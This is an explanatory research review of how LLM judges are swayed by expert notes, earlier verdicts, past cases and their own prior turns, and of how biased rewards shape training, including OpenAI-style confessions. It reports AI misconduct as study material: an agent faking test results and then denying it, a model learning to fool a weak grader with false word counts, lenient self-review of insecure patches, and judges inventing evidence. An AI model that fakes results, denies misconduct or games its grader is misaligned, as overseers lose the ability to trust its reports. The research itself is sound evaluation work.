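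Some of the added errors may have been real, since the runs had failed, so the percentages measure how much each note influenced the judge, not how often it misled the judge. They also come from only one model. Still, the order is useful for designing a pipeline. Reviewers who ask the judge to check a specific point influence it much less than those who state a conclusion, and their notes may be just as useful.

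The source matters in other tasks too. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that nine others had all given the same answer. When that answer was wrong, the models followed it in 36.5% of reading-comprehension questions if it was attributed to experts and 16.0% if it was attributed to other language models. The headline flip rates for the expert's note may therefore overstate the effect of an earlier AI verdict, which is what most automated pipelines pass along.

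Failure notes generally had more effect than success notes. On the database tasks, a false failure note overturned 61% of correct passes, while a false success note overturned 34% of correct fails. The figures were 50% and 18% for file tasks, 53% and 14% for web research, and 28% and 5% for terminal tasks. Software fixes were the exception, at 21% and 36%. The records of those runs include tests that the agent's code had passed, which presumably makes it hard to convince a judge that the code failed. The researchers also suspect that the models may have seen this well-known benchmark in training.

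### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

For each harmful flip, *Grounded but Not Immune* compares the judge's investigation with and without the note. A panel of three models sorted the flips into what the paper calls over-trust, hallucination and under-investigation.

In cases of over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then gives the opposite verdict. One agent had to add 200 customers to a database. The judge counted the rows, checked the required fields, and concluded that the migration had worked, but still marked the run as failed, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet.

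Hallucination means that the judge invents evidence to support the note's verdict. In one file task, the judge confirmed that the agent had sorted all nine files correctly by size. It then concluded that the agent must have worked in a backup folder, although its own check had shown that this folder was the workspace it was supposed to assess.

When a judge investigates too little, it stops at the first sign that the note is right. One agent had to analyse a company database with about 240,000 current salaries, but built its own tables with 12 invented employees. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and found the problem. When given a note that the work was complete, it made 11 calls, never looked at the real tables and rated the work 95% complete.

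The open-weight judges' errors were spread more evenly over the three types. Three people independently classified 97 of the flips without seeing the panel's answers, and their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination (invented evidence). The panel agreed with them on 74% of cases but labelled 26 flips as hallucination, while the people labelled only 9 that way. Over-trust is therefore well established as the main problem, and hallucination is probably rarer than the panel found.

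### Whether deferring is rational

The experiments were designed to deceive these judges. They were not told that the prior scores were random or that the expert's note was false, so perhaps they were right to give the scores and the note some weight.

The best support for this comes from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when its source seemed credible, and more often still as the source's stated accuracy increased. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models usually sided with the source. It made little difference whether the user would see the reply, so the models were apparently not just trying to please. The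 researchers see deference as a generally useful ability misused, and argue that a change of answer should be judged by the information available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct.

Models that were better at resisting bad information also tended to resist good information. In one comparison, half of the questions were ones the models had initially got wrong, each paired with a claim for the right answer. On these questions, Claude Opus 5, which was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, adopted the right answer in 21% of cases when it came from a user and 27% when it came from a credible source. Sonnet 5 adopted it in 78% and 98% of cases, respectively.

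For Kapetanovic and colleagues' judges too, the size of the average shift isn't enough to show whether the prior score had too much influence. In both of the GPT-4.1 tests described above, the average score moved about a quarter of the way toward the average prior score. Moving halfway would be reasonable if the prior score were a second opinion on the same text from an equally reliable grader. But it was a score for an earlier draft, which the judge could not see and the author had since revised, so it deserved less weight, and even a quarter may be too much.

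On the summary, the judge scored almost exactly as if it were averaging its own score with the earlier one, which could be rational. On the creative text, an earlier score of 3.9, a near pass, had the same effect as a 1.0. A judge that treated the earlier score as evidence of quality should have lowered its own score more for the 1.0.

The industry data show how much wrong labels reduce the judge's accuracy, but not whether the judge should have ignored the classifier. Without the labels, GPT-4.1 got 215 of the 441 items right and the classifier got 219, so the old labels were about as accurate as GPT-4.1's own judgement. On the 222 items the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave 23 fewer correct answers when it saw the labels. The researchers never showed it the correct labels for the other 219 items, 52 of which it had misjudged on its own. If those labels had led it to correct more than 23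 of the 52 errors without causing new ones, GPT-4.1 would have been more accurate overall with the classifier's labels than without them.

A similar calculation is possible for *Grounded but Not Immune*, because the correct outcomes are known. Let $H$ be the number of correct verdicts that a contradicting note overturns, $C$ the number of wrong verdicts that it corrects, and $a$ the share of notes that are true. If notes that agree with the judge change nothing and the flip rates stay the same, notes improve accuracy when

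$$a\,C > (1-a)\,H, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a > \frac{H}{H+C}$$

For Opus, $H$ was 287 and $C$ was 150, so notes would have to be true at least 66% of the time. For Sonnet, with 78 and 81, the threshold is 49%. A real expert's notes would presumably exceed both thresholds. If 90% of the notes were true, Opus's accuracy would rise from 76% to about 87%. In the experiment it fell to 62%, because the notes always contradicted Opus's judgments, which were usually right, so most of the notes were false.

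Deferring to an expert's note can be a good policy on average and still produce verdicts that the judge's own evidence rules out. In the database example, the judge was 99% confident of success without the note and 70% confident of failure with it. The note therefore reduced the judge's odds of success from 99:1 to 3:7, a factor of 231. By Bayes' rule, that would be justified only if the expert made about one mistake in every 232 reviews, and the prompt gave no such track record. Models' stated confidence is a rough measure, but it would have to be very far off to make this update reasonable.

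Kawada and Kellis found the same gap between checking and deciding. In some logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. The paper describes a model's choice between two answers with a weight $w$ on its original opinion:

$$\text{log-odds after} = w \times \text{log-odds before} + \text{push from the suggestion}$$

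Bayes' rule requires $w = 1$, where $w$ is the weight on the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the model's initial belief. On arithmetic problems, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured. At 0.4, a model that was 99% sure would drop to 86% before the suggestion is given any weight. Trust in the source can't justify this, because the source's reliability belongs in the term for the suggestion.

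A more direct test is to state how reliable the source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with four-option questions and two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. If a source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its suggestion should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

$$\Delta(r) = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

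The correct shift is zero when the source is 25% accurate, which is pure guessing, and negative below that. Both models still moved towards the suggested answer when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25%, and even when it gave it as 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still moved the models slightly towards the suggested answer on average.

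These are tiny models answering exam questions, and the larger models in the study by Shapira and colleagues did respond to stated accuracy. But the results from the tiny models show that a model can give weight to a source it has been told is worthless, which no theory of rational trust allows. Too much deference does not always make the answer worse, however. *BASIL* (2025) found that social pressure usually reduced the error of models that otherwise revised their answers too little, because it happened to push them in the right direction.

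A fair test for graders would use earlier verdicts that are right at a known rate, state that rate in the prompt, and compare the judge's accuracy with the best achievable by combining the earlier verdict with the judge's own opinion. The messaging data would suit this test well because the classifier's real labels were right about half the time. The test would only require showing GPT-4.1 the 219 correct labels along with the 222 wrong ones.

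## Verdicts on other cases and the grader's own earlier turns

The earlier scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues added were for the same item the judge was grading. Graders also see verdicts on other items, either from earlier in the same conversation or from a lookup of similar past decisions. These verdicts are at most indirect evidence about the current item. An AI agent gets a related signal when a developer asks it to review what it has just done. For example, a coding agent may write a patch and then decide whether the patch is ready to merge, with the patch still in its own earlier turn.

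Earlier cases can influence a new verdict in two opposite ways. A teacher who has just failed ten essays may fail the eleventh out of habit, which is a conformity effect caused by the earlier marks. The teacher may also give the eleventh a higher mark than it deserves because it looks good next to ten bad essays, which is a contrast effect. Bad essays usually get bad marks, so an experiment that changes the essays and the marks together measures only the net result of the two effects.

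### A run of earlier verdicts

Temkit tested 12 models on 63 items, 21 each on whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. The models judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges, in which 90%, 50% or 10% of the answers were "yes". Temkit scripted these exchanges so that every verdict in them was correct. Each condition ran ten times, and the full dataset has 84,088 calls.

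The average bias score of about five percentage points is hard to interpret because it mixes scores that measure changes in opposite directions. Temkit counts the change in "yes" answers after a mostly "yes" history, but it counts the change in "no" answers after a mostly "no" or balanced one. The table converts all the scores into changes in the share of "yes" answers.

| Earlier verdicts | Temkit's average score | Change in "yes" answers |
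|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.11 | +11 points |
| Half "yes", half "no" | −0.10 | +10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.05 | +5 points |

By the formula in Temkit's paper, every kind of history made "yes" more common, by about nine points on average, and a run of rejections had the largest effect. This conflicts with Temkit's description of the result as a pull towards whichever answer dominated the history.

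Two other results in the paper fit the converted figures better than the description. GPT-4.1 Nano initially gave the code items an average approval probability of 13%, and mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories both raised it. The same model rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" in all ten fresh conversations. After ten exchanges that were mostly rejections, it accepted the comment all ten times.

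Contrast could explain this. The comments in the moderation task range from constructive discussion to hate speech and threats, and an insult about an idea looks mild next to a threat. Contrast could also explain why models answered "yes" about six points less often after a mostly "yes" history than after a mostly "no" one. But it doesn't explain why a balanced history raised approvals by 10 points. Perhaps the judges were stricter when they had no other items to compare with.

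The trivia control described earlier shows that earlier judging matters more than the length of the conversation. Temkit concludes from it that the direction of the earlier verdicts causes most of the effect, but the control can't show this because the verdicts that the trivia replaced were half "yes" and half "no".

Five exchanges of history had practically the same effect as 50. Temkit also placed five negatively skewed exchanges at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-exchange conversation in which the other 45 were balanced. The average score was between −0.36 and −0.39 wherever they were, which Temkit takes as evidence that any five skewed exchanges are enough to produce the effect. However, the same two models averaged about −0.38 on the same code items after 50 balanced exchanges (−0.30 for one and −0.45 for the other), so the five skewed exchanges may have added nothing.

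Mostly "no" histories moved the answers 1.52 times as much as mostly "yes" histories. Temkit compared the size of the shift item by item and ignored its direction, so this result doesn't depend on how the signs are read. If the converted figures are right, the mostly "no" histories pushed the answers towards approval.

The effect was also larger where a model was unsure. Temkit's effect size was 0.36 for items on which a model's fresh answers were most divided and 0.15 for items that it always answered the same way. A person's sense of which items are borderline predicted a model's uncertainty poorly. Of the measurements on items that Temkit had labelled ambiguous, 79% came from models that gave the same answer in every fresh conversation.

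Among models from OpenAI, and among those from Anthropic, the larger ones had smaller effects. For example, the average score was 12 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 4 for GPT-5.2. Qwen3 4B, a small model, had a modest average score with the opposite sign.

Missing answers make the size of the effect less certain. About 7% of responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", and such responses were more common in fresh conversations (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%). Temkit calculated that the overall effect size would fall from 0.17 to 0.025 if every missing answer had gone whichever way weakened the result most, and rise to 0.32 if every one had strengthened it. Neither extreme is plausible. There were also only 63 items, and five outside annotators often disagreed about which of them were clear or ambiguous, particularly for code.

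Scripted histories may differ from the ones judges create themselves. Temkit therefore had three models judge all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, with the good items first and the bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. But the items were also getting worse, so the models might have given the same answers without any history.

### Past decisions and past facts

Yao and colleagues separated the two influences that Temkit's histories combined. They used 65 refund and claim requests under paraphrases of nine real policies, including ones from Airbnb, Apple and the US tax authority. All were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had approved each request in one to three of four trial runs. For each request, the researchers wrote six near-copies with one to five details changed, three of which deserved approval under the policy and three denial.

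The model saw three of the near-copies as past cases. Their recorded decisions were all "approve", all "deny", or all missing. Its instructions were to apply the written criteria to the facts of the new request, and those facts never changed. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request.

| Decision recorded on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
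|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 38.5 points in one column and 44.9 in the other. The average, 41.7 points, is the label effect, a clear case of conformity. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, approvals were 26.2 points lower after past cases that deserved approval than after past cases that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues call this the facts contrast. They note a similar result by Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones.

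When the records are correct, the two effects partly cancel. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests shown alongside rightly approved past cases and 28.7% of those shown alongside rightly denied ones, a difference of only 15 points. A developer who tested only correct records would see mild conformity and miss the two larger effects behind it. Both approval rates are below the 55.1% recorded without past cases, so even accurate records made the model stricter on these requests.

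GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern as DeepSeek, with a label effect of 32.7 points and a facts contrast of 21.0. On a separate set of invented policies, the label effect was about 31 points for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers didn't measure the facts contrast in Haiku.

### The Steam refund

In one of the 65 requests, a customer bought a co-op survival game on Steam nine days ago, has played it for three hours, and complains that an update removed the online co-op mode advertised on the store page. The policy guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours. Anyone outside those limits can still ask for a review, but a refund isn't guaranteed. This customer is an hour over the playtime limit but has a reasonable complaint.

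DeepSeek approved the refund in one of six runs without past cases. The researchers then added three past cases with the same complaint about the co-op mode, each with a reason for denial. The first customer wanted a refund of in-game currency, which the policy excludes. The second had lost the right to a refund because of a cheating ban on the game. The third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours.

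DeepSeek approved the new request in all six runs when the verdict recorded on these cases was "approve", and in none of six when it was "deny". The stated reason in one approval was that the customer's complaint was valid grounds for a discretionary refund "as in similar past cases".

There is some reason to follow the records here, because the policy leaves such requests to discretion and earlier approvals are evidence of how the company uses it. But two of the three recorded approvals contradict explicit rules, which is a good reason to distrust them. DeepSeek's stated reason mentions only the complaint that all the cases share and none of the differences between them.

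The same request also shows why the facts contrast has to be averaged over many requests. Its playing time was three hours, and the three near-copies that deserved approval differed from it only in taking between 40 minutes and an hour and a half. Three hours looks long next to those, and DeepSeek approved the request in none of six runs when no decisions were recorded. But it also approved none next to the cases that deserved denial. The approval rate was already close to zero, so this request could not show a contrast.

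### Whether the facts contrast is a mistake

A model might have good reason to be harsher after seeing strong cases, because they could help it notice a requirement that the new request fails. If that were the whole explanation, seeing those cases first should lower approvals mainly for requests that deserve denial.

Yao and colleagues checked this with three human annotators, who judged 40 of the requests from the policy and the facts alone. They agreed that 19 should be approved, that 20 should be denied, and that one lacked enough information. The facts contrast was 24.6 points on the requests they would approve and 23.3 on those they would deny, so it moved the model away from the human answer in the first group about as much as towards it in the second. With so few requests, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −25 to +24 points, so the true effects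 could differ considerably.

The annotators' answers don't show why the contrast occurs. The strong cases may raise the model's standard in general, which would be a contrast bias. Or the model may compare the new request with them and count every missing feature against it, even one that the rules don't require. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need past cases that deserve approval under rules unrelated to the new request. If approvals still fell, the missing features couldn't be the cause.

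Most of the contrast came from past cases that deserved approval. In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues compared each set of past cases with a lookup that returned nothing. Cases that deserved approval lowered approvals of the current request by 22.3 points, while cases that deserved denial raised them by 6.7 points, which could be chance.

### Less similar cases

Near-copies of a request are the strongest possible precedents, but most real archives probably contain few of them. In the second experiment, Yao and colleagues also showed DeepSeek the near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The label effect fell from 42.7 points to 9.0. The facts contrast fell only from 29.0 to 22.3, and that drop could be chance. Apparently, recorded decisions matter most when the past case closely matches the new one, while good past cases make a request look worse even when they concern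 a different request.

Whether conformity or contrast is stronger can therefore depend on how similar the cases are. With correctly labelled near-copies, conformity was stronger by 15 points in the main experiment. With less similar cases, the published averages imply that DeepSeek approved about 7 points less often after rightly approved cases than after rightly denied ones, so contrast was slightly stronger.

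In another test, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases under the same policy before each request, in the same conversation, and got them all right. It then approved the new request 9.4 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, though this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The six-point difference in Temkit's converted scores has the same direction, and both experiments used accurate verdicts on items that weren't near-copies. In a batch of unrelated items, a run of rejections may therefore help the next item slightly, which is the opposite of the conformity a developer might worry about.

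Both studies found larger effects on uncertain cases. When Yao and colleagues showed precedents from another request, the label effect was 11.5 points on their close calls and 4.0 points on 72 other cases, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. The headline figure of 41.7 points therefore applies to close calls shown with near-copies. The researchers wrote the requests and the near-copies themselves, so the effect of a company's real archive is still unknown.

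### Rating an action in the grader's own turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate an action, such as a code patch or a leaked document. They kept the action fixed and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented it in a fresh conversation. In another version, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. The researchers also had models write something and rate it within a single response.

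Most models rated an action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn, though not in every task. In one test, comments planted in a code repository had tricked a model into writing an insecure patch. The model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Large reversals in the other direction, with the model's own action rated as riskier, were five to ten times rarer.

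These measurements show a bias in ratings, but they don't show that any model was trying to protect itself. Khullar and colleagues stress that the effect appears in models that are very unlikely to be scheming.

GPT-5 rated its own patches less accurately when it had just written them than when it saw them in a fresh conversation, even though a model that has just written a patch might know something about it that a fresh reader doesn't. The researchers ran each patch against the software's test suite and checked how well GPT-5's ratings separated patches that passed from patches that failed. They again used the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random broken one. It was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when they were in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same response.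 Ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so the higher ratings were mostly undeserved.

### Implied and stated authorship

Telling a model that it wrote something has little effect on its rating. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in fresh conversations and said that the model had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions. The ratings fell much more when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn, even though the prompt didn't name an author. An audit that only adds a line such as "you wrote this" would miss most of the bias.

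The bias also depends on whether the model really produced the text. When the researchers placed one model's patch in another model's previous turn, the bias was usually much smaller and often absent. This rules out the simplest explanation, that models rate generously whenever the request comes in a follow-up question. The models apparently respond to something in their own output, but the experiments don't show what.

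The results were less consistent for text that a model hadn't written. Ratings still shifted in a set of computer-use scenarios that the researchers had supplied. For supplied essays, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B. Yao and colleagues also found that the label effect was similar wherever the past cases appeared. It was 43.4 points in the user's turn, 46.3 in the model's own turn and 40.8 in the result of a lookup. However, the researchers had supplied all of these cases, including those in the model's own turn.

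This creates a problem for developers, who usually test a grader on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an area under the curve of 0.99, even when the patches appeared in its own turn. A developer relying on that result would expect an agent to review its own patches nearly perfectly. Both the grader and the author differ between this result and GPT-5's 0.92, but the researchers also tested every pairing of models and found the bias mostly where the grader and the author were the same.

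In OpenAI's confessions, a model similarly reports on an answer from its own earlier turn. These results don't necessarily apply there, because training for honest confessions may counteract the leniency. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and models that are now old, and didn't test long runs in which an agent reviews hundreds of its own actions.

LLM judges can be too generous to their own work, but they can also abandon their own verdicts under pressure. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), they often reversed a verdict when someone challenged it later in the same conversation, especially if the challenger claimed authority. Their new justifications often had little in common with the old ones, and some of the reversals reduced agreement with human preferences.

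### Why one correction would not fix all of these

Adjusting a grader's output to offset conformity could backfire. Suppose a developer makes approval slightly harder whenever the past cases were approved. In Yao and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek approved 18.5 points more often next to three wrongly approved past cases than it did without past cases, so the adjustment would help. Next to three rightly approved ones, it approved 11 points less often, so the adjustment would make an already strict model stricter. The recorded decisions are identical in both situations, so the developer can't use them to decide which way to adjust. Deleting them would remove the label effect but leave the contrast with the past cases' facts.

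Leniency towards the grader's own work needs a different correction. If a developer subtracted one point from every rating that GPT-5 gives its own patches, the average would fall, but the patches would stay in the same order and the area under the curve would still be 0.92. A useful correction would subtract more from broken patches than from working ones, but a developer who could do that reliably would have little need for the rating. For some models grading supplied essays, the correction would need to add points instead of subtracting them.

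The effects can also occur together. Suppose an agent writes and reviews ten patches in one conversation, and rejects the first nine because they are bad. When it reviews the tenth, conformity would lower the rating, while contrast with the bad patches and the agent's authorship of the new one would both raise it. No published experiment seems to vary all three, so nobody knows whether the tenth patch would be rated too high or too low.

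## How a biased reward changes what a model learns

When a grader's scores are the reward in training, the model can learn to behave in ways that the grader's biases favour. The size of a bias is a poor guide to whether this will happen. A grader that takes three points off every answer after earlier misconduct may not change what the model learns at all, but one that takes slightly more off honest answers than dishonest ones can teach the model to lie.

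### What a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual description of the preferences that a reward model learns from is the Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds on it to train language models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the reward, the probability that people prefer the first answer is

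$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, in which $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

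For a single pair, the loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

To see what a past-behaviour signal does to this loss, write the signal $m$ separately from the rest of the prompt and split the reward into three parts:

$$r(x,y,m) = q(x,y) + b(x,m) + h(x,y,m)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the answer. The context offset, $b$, is an amount that the signal adds equally to every answer given in the same context. The interaction, $h$, is whatever the signal adds to some answers and not to others. The difference between two answers' rewards is then

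$$r_1 - r_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (h_1 - h_2)$$

The offset cancels out of the loss, so training on that loss can't correct it. A reward model could score every answer after a harmful request ten points lower and still fit the preference data perfectly. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes this as a well-known under-specification of such models, and notes that some developers normalise the rewards to average zero for each prompt.

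The interaction between past behaviour and the answer doesn't cancel when two answers are compared, and it can come from the training data. If the people who compared the answers tended to prefer ones that played down earlier misconduct, the loss would train the reward model to score such answers higher.

### Training on several answers to one prompt

Reinforcement learning can cancel the offset in a similar way. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt and the grader scores each of them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward $\bar r$ and divides by a measure of spread $s$, usually the standard deviation:

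$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding the same offset to every reward changes $r_i$ and $\bar r$ by the same amount and doesn't change $s$, so the advantages stay the same.

*VeriGate* (2026) proves a slightly stronger result for its own version of GRPO, which rewards the separate steps of a solution. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by the same positive number makes no difference either. If earlier misconduct merely halved the gaps between answers' scores, that would count as an interaction, but it would not affect this kind of training. In practice, smaller gaps would probably make random errors in the scores matter more.

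The same holds for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the best policy as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An offset multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

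Training doesn't always reach that ideal, however, and with some methods an offset can change the updates along the way. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that this happens with PPO, an older method. PPO subtracts a second network's prediction of the reward, so the offset should matter less once that network has learned to predict it.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a coding agent faked two test results early in a conversation, and the user now asks whether the program is ready to release. The agent writes four answers, and a grader uses a fairly lenient rubric to score each from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity and tone. The rubric doesn't cover earlier conduct, so a grader that follows it should give the scores in the first column of numbers.

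In the second column, the grader takes two points off every answer because of the faked results. In the third, it takes another four points off the answer that admits to them.

| Answer | Rubric score | Same deduction for all | Extra deduction for admitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that two results were fake, so the program isn't ready | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Denies any problem and says the program is ready | 7 | 5 | 5 |
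| Evades the question politely | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Talks about something else | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The next table shows the share each answer would have after training on these rewards, assuming each answer starts at 25%, $\beta$ is 2 and training reaches the ideal policy.

| Answer | Advantage, first two gradings | Advantage, third grading | Final share, first two gradings | Final share, third grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
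| Admits | +1.18 | 0.00 | 62% | 18% |
| Denies | +0.39 | +1.07 | 23% | 49% |
| Evades | 0.00 | +0.53 | 14% | 29% |
| Something else | −1.57 | −1.60 | 2% | 4% |

Deducting the same amount from every answer's reward changes nothing, but an extra deduction from the admission's reward makes denial the most common answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the extra deduction lowers the admission's chance of beating the denial in a direct comparison from 88% to 12%.

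The denial's reward is 5 in both the second and third gradings, but its advantage almost triples because the group's average has fallen. Huang, Li and colleagues (*SetGRPO*, 2026) observed this kind of spillover in real training data. They had the same grader score fixed groups of answers twice, and found that when the two scores for one answer differed, the advantages of the whole group shifted.

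The admission's advantage in the third grading is zero, so the first update would barely discourage it. Later updates would discourage it more, because denials become more common and raise the average reward. A typical group might then contain two denials, an evasion and an admission, with rewards of 5, 5, 4 and 3. The average is 4.25, and the admission's reward is 1.25 below it.

The denial scores higher than the admission once the extra deduction for admitting exceeds two points, the gap between their rubric scores. If the grader could hardly tell that the denial was false and gave it 8.5, a deduction of more than half a point would be enough. A slight bias against admissions therefore does the most damage when lies are hard to spot.

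It may also be hard to undo. For a model that either admits or denies, with probability $p$ of admitting, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of admitting is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{admit}} - r_{\text{deny}})$$

The first factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, so in the second case a corrected grader would initially restore honesty about one twenty-fifth as fast. The model rarely admits anything, so there is little for the new reward to reinforce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait like this more or less common.

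The average score shift can't reveal any of this. It is −3 in the third grading, but a uniform deduction of three points would have the same average and do no harm. A better measure compares how the signal changes the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

$$D = \big[r(y_1,m) - r(y_1,\varnothing)\big] - \big[r(y_2,m) - r(y_2,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ means the signal is absent. For the admission and the denial, $D$ is (3 − 9) − (5 − 7), or −4. Kapetanovic and colleagues had only one text for each task, so their experiment can't separate an offset from an interaction. Their judges' lower scores would matter in a revision loop with a pass mark, but nobody can tell from them whether a model trained on those judges' scores would learn anything different.

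### When an offset does matter

An offset stops being harmless once training uses the score for anything except comparing answers to the same prompt. In the simplest case, a developer sets a pass mark of 6 on the rubric and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first three answers pass without a deduction, but only the admission passes with two points off, which happens to favour honesty. With four points off, nothing passes, so all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. A scale with a lowest score can cause a similar problem, because an answer already at the bottom can't lose any more points, so a deduction shrinks the gap between it and higher-scoring answers.

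Developers sometimes filter training data by keeping only the highest-scoring conversations, then train the model to imitate them. An offset that lowers the scores of conversations with past misconduct would remove many of them, even if the model handled the aftermath well. The remaining data would have plenty of examples of good behaviour in conversations where nothing has gone wrong, but few of a model owning up to a mistake or repairing it.

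Comparisons across prompts have the same weakness. *VeriGate* notes that objectives built from absolute scores generally change when an offset is added. For example, if the training software normalises rewards over a mixed batch of prompts, the best answer after a harmful request may fall below the batch's average and become less likely. Safety classifiers influenced by the prompt could cause this when developers use their outputs as rewards. A company that compares two chatbots by their average reward in real use would also disadvantage the one with worse-behaved users.

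A deduction for earlier misconduct works differently when the trained model itself misbehaved in the same episode. Suppose a group contains several complete runs of an agent, some of which cheated at the third step. The deduction isn't an offset here, because it applies to only some runs, and it discourages cheating, as it should. If all the runs instead continued from a saved point after the cheating, the deduction would apply equally to all of them and be an offset again.

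Even a justified deduction can discourage honesty. Suppose a grader deducts two points whenever it detects cheating, which it does every time the agent admits it and 30% of the time otherwise. An agent that cheats then loses two points if it admits it and an average of 0.6 if it doesn't. Both penalties discourage cheating, but an agent that still cheats scores an average of 1.4 points higher by staying quiet. This difference comes from the detection rate, since the grader deducts the same amount for any cheating it detects.

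### Separate rewards for confessions

OpenAI tries to remove that penalty with confessions, which have a separate reward for honesty. In a confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. The grader scores this report for completeness and accuracy.

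In the coding example, the agent would keep whatever reward it had earned for its answer to the user, and could earn a second reward by admitting the faked results in its report. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect the reward for doing so, and still keep what it gained from the misconduct. As a result, confessions only make misconduct visible and don't discourage it.

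OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that differed from the training tasks and were designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, which appears to be a share of all answers, not of violations. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of answers, for instance, it would have failed to confess to 11% of the violations.

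The most informative experiment deliberately used a weak grader. The grader scored both the main answers and the confessions on tasks that prescribed the number of words in each sentence, and it was bad at counting. Training on its grades taught the model to fool it in the main answers, partly by adding false word counts, but also made the confessions more accurate. By the end of training, the model confessed to nearly all of its violations.

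Barak and colleagues explain this by the effort that each option takes. In a hard programming task, a real solution might have a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more. In the confession, the model can simply show how the trick worked, which is easy to write and easy to check. Let $p_h$ be the probability that the grader accepts an honest report and $p_f$ the probability that it accepts a false one. If the only reward is for acceptance, honesty pays when

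$$p_h > p_f$$

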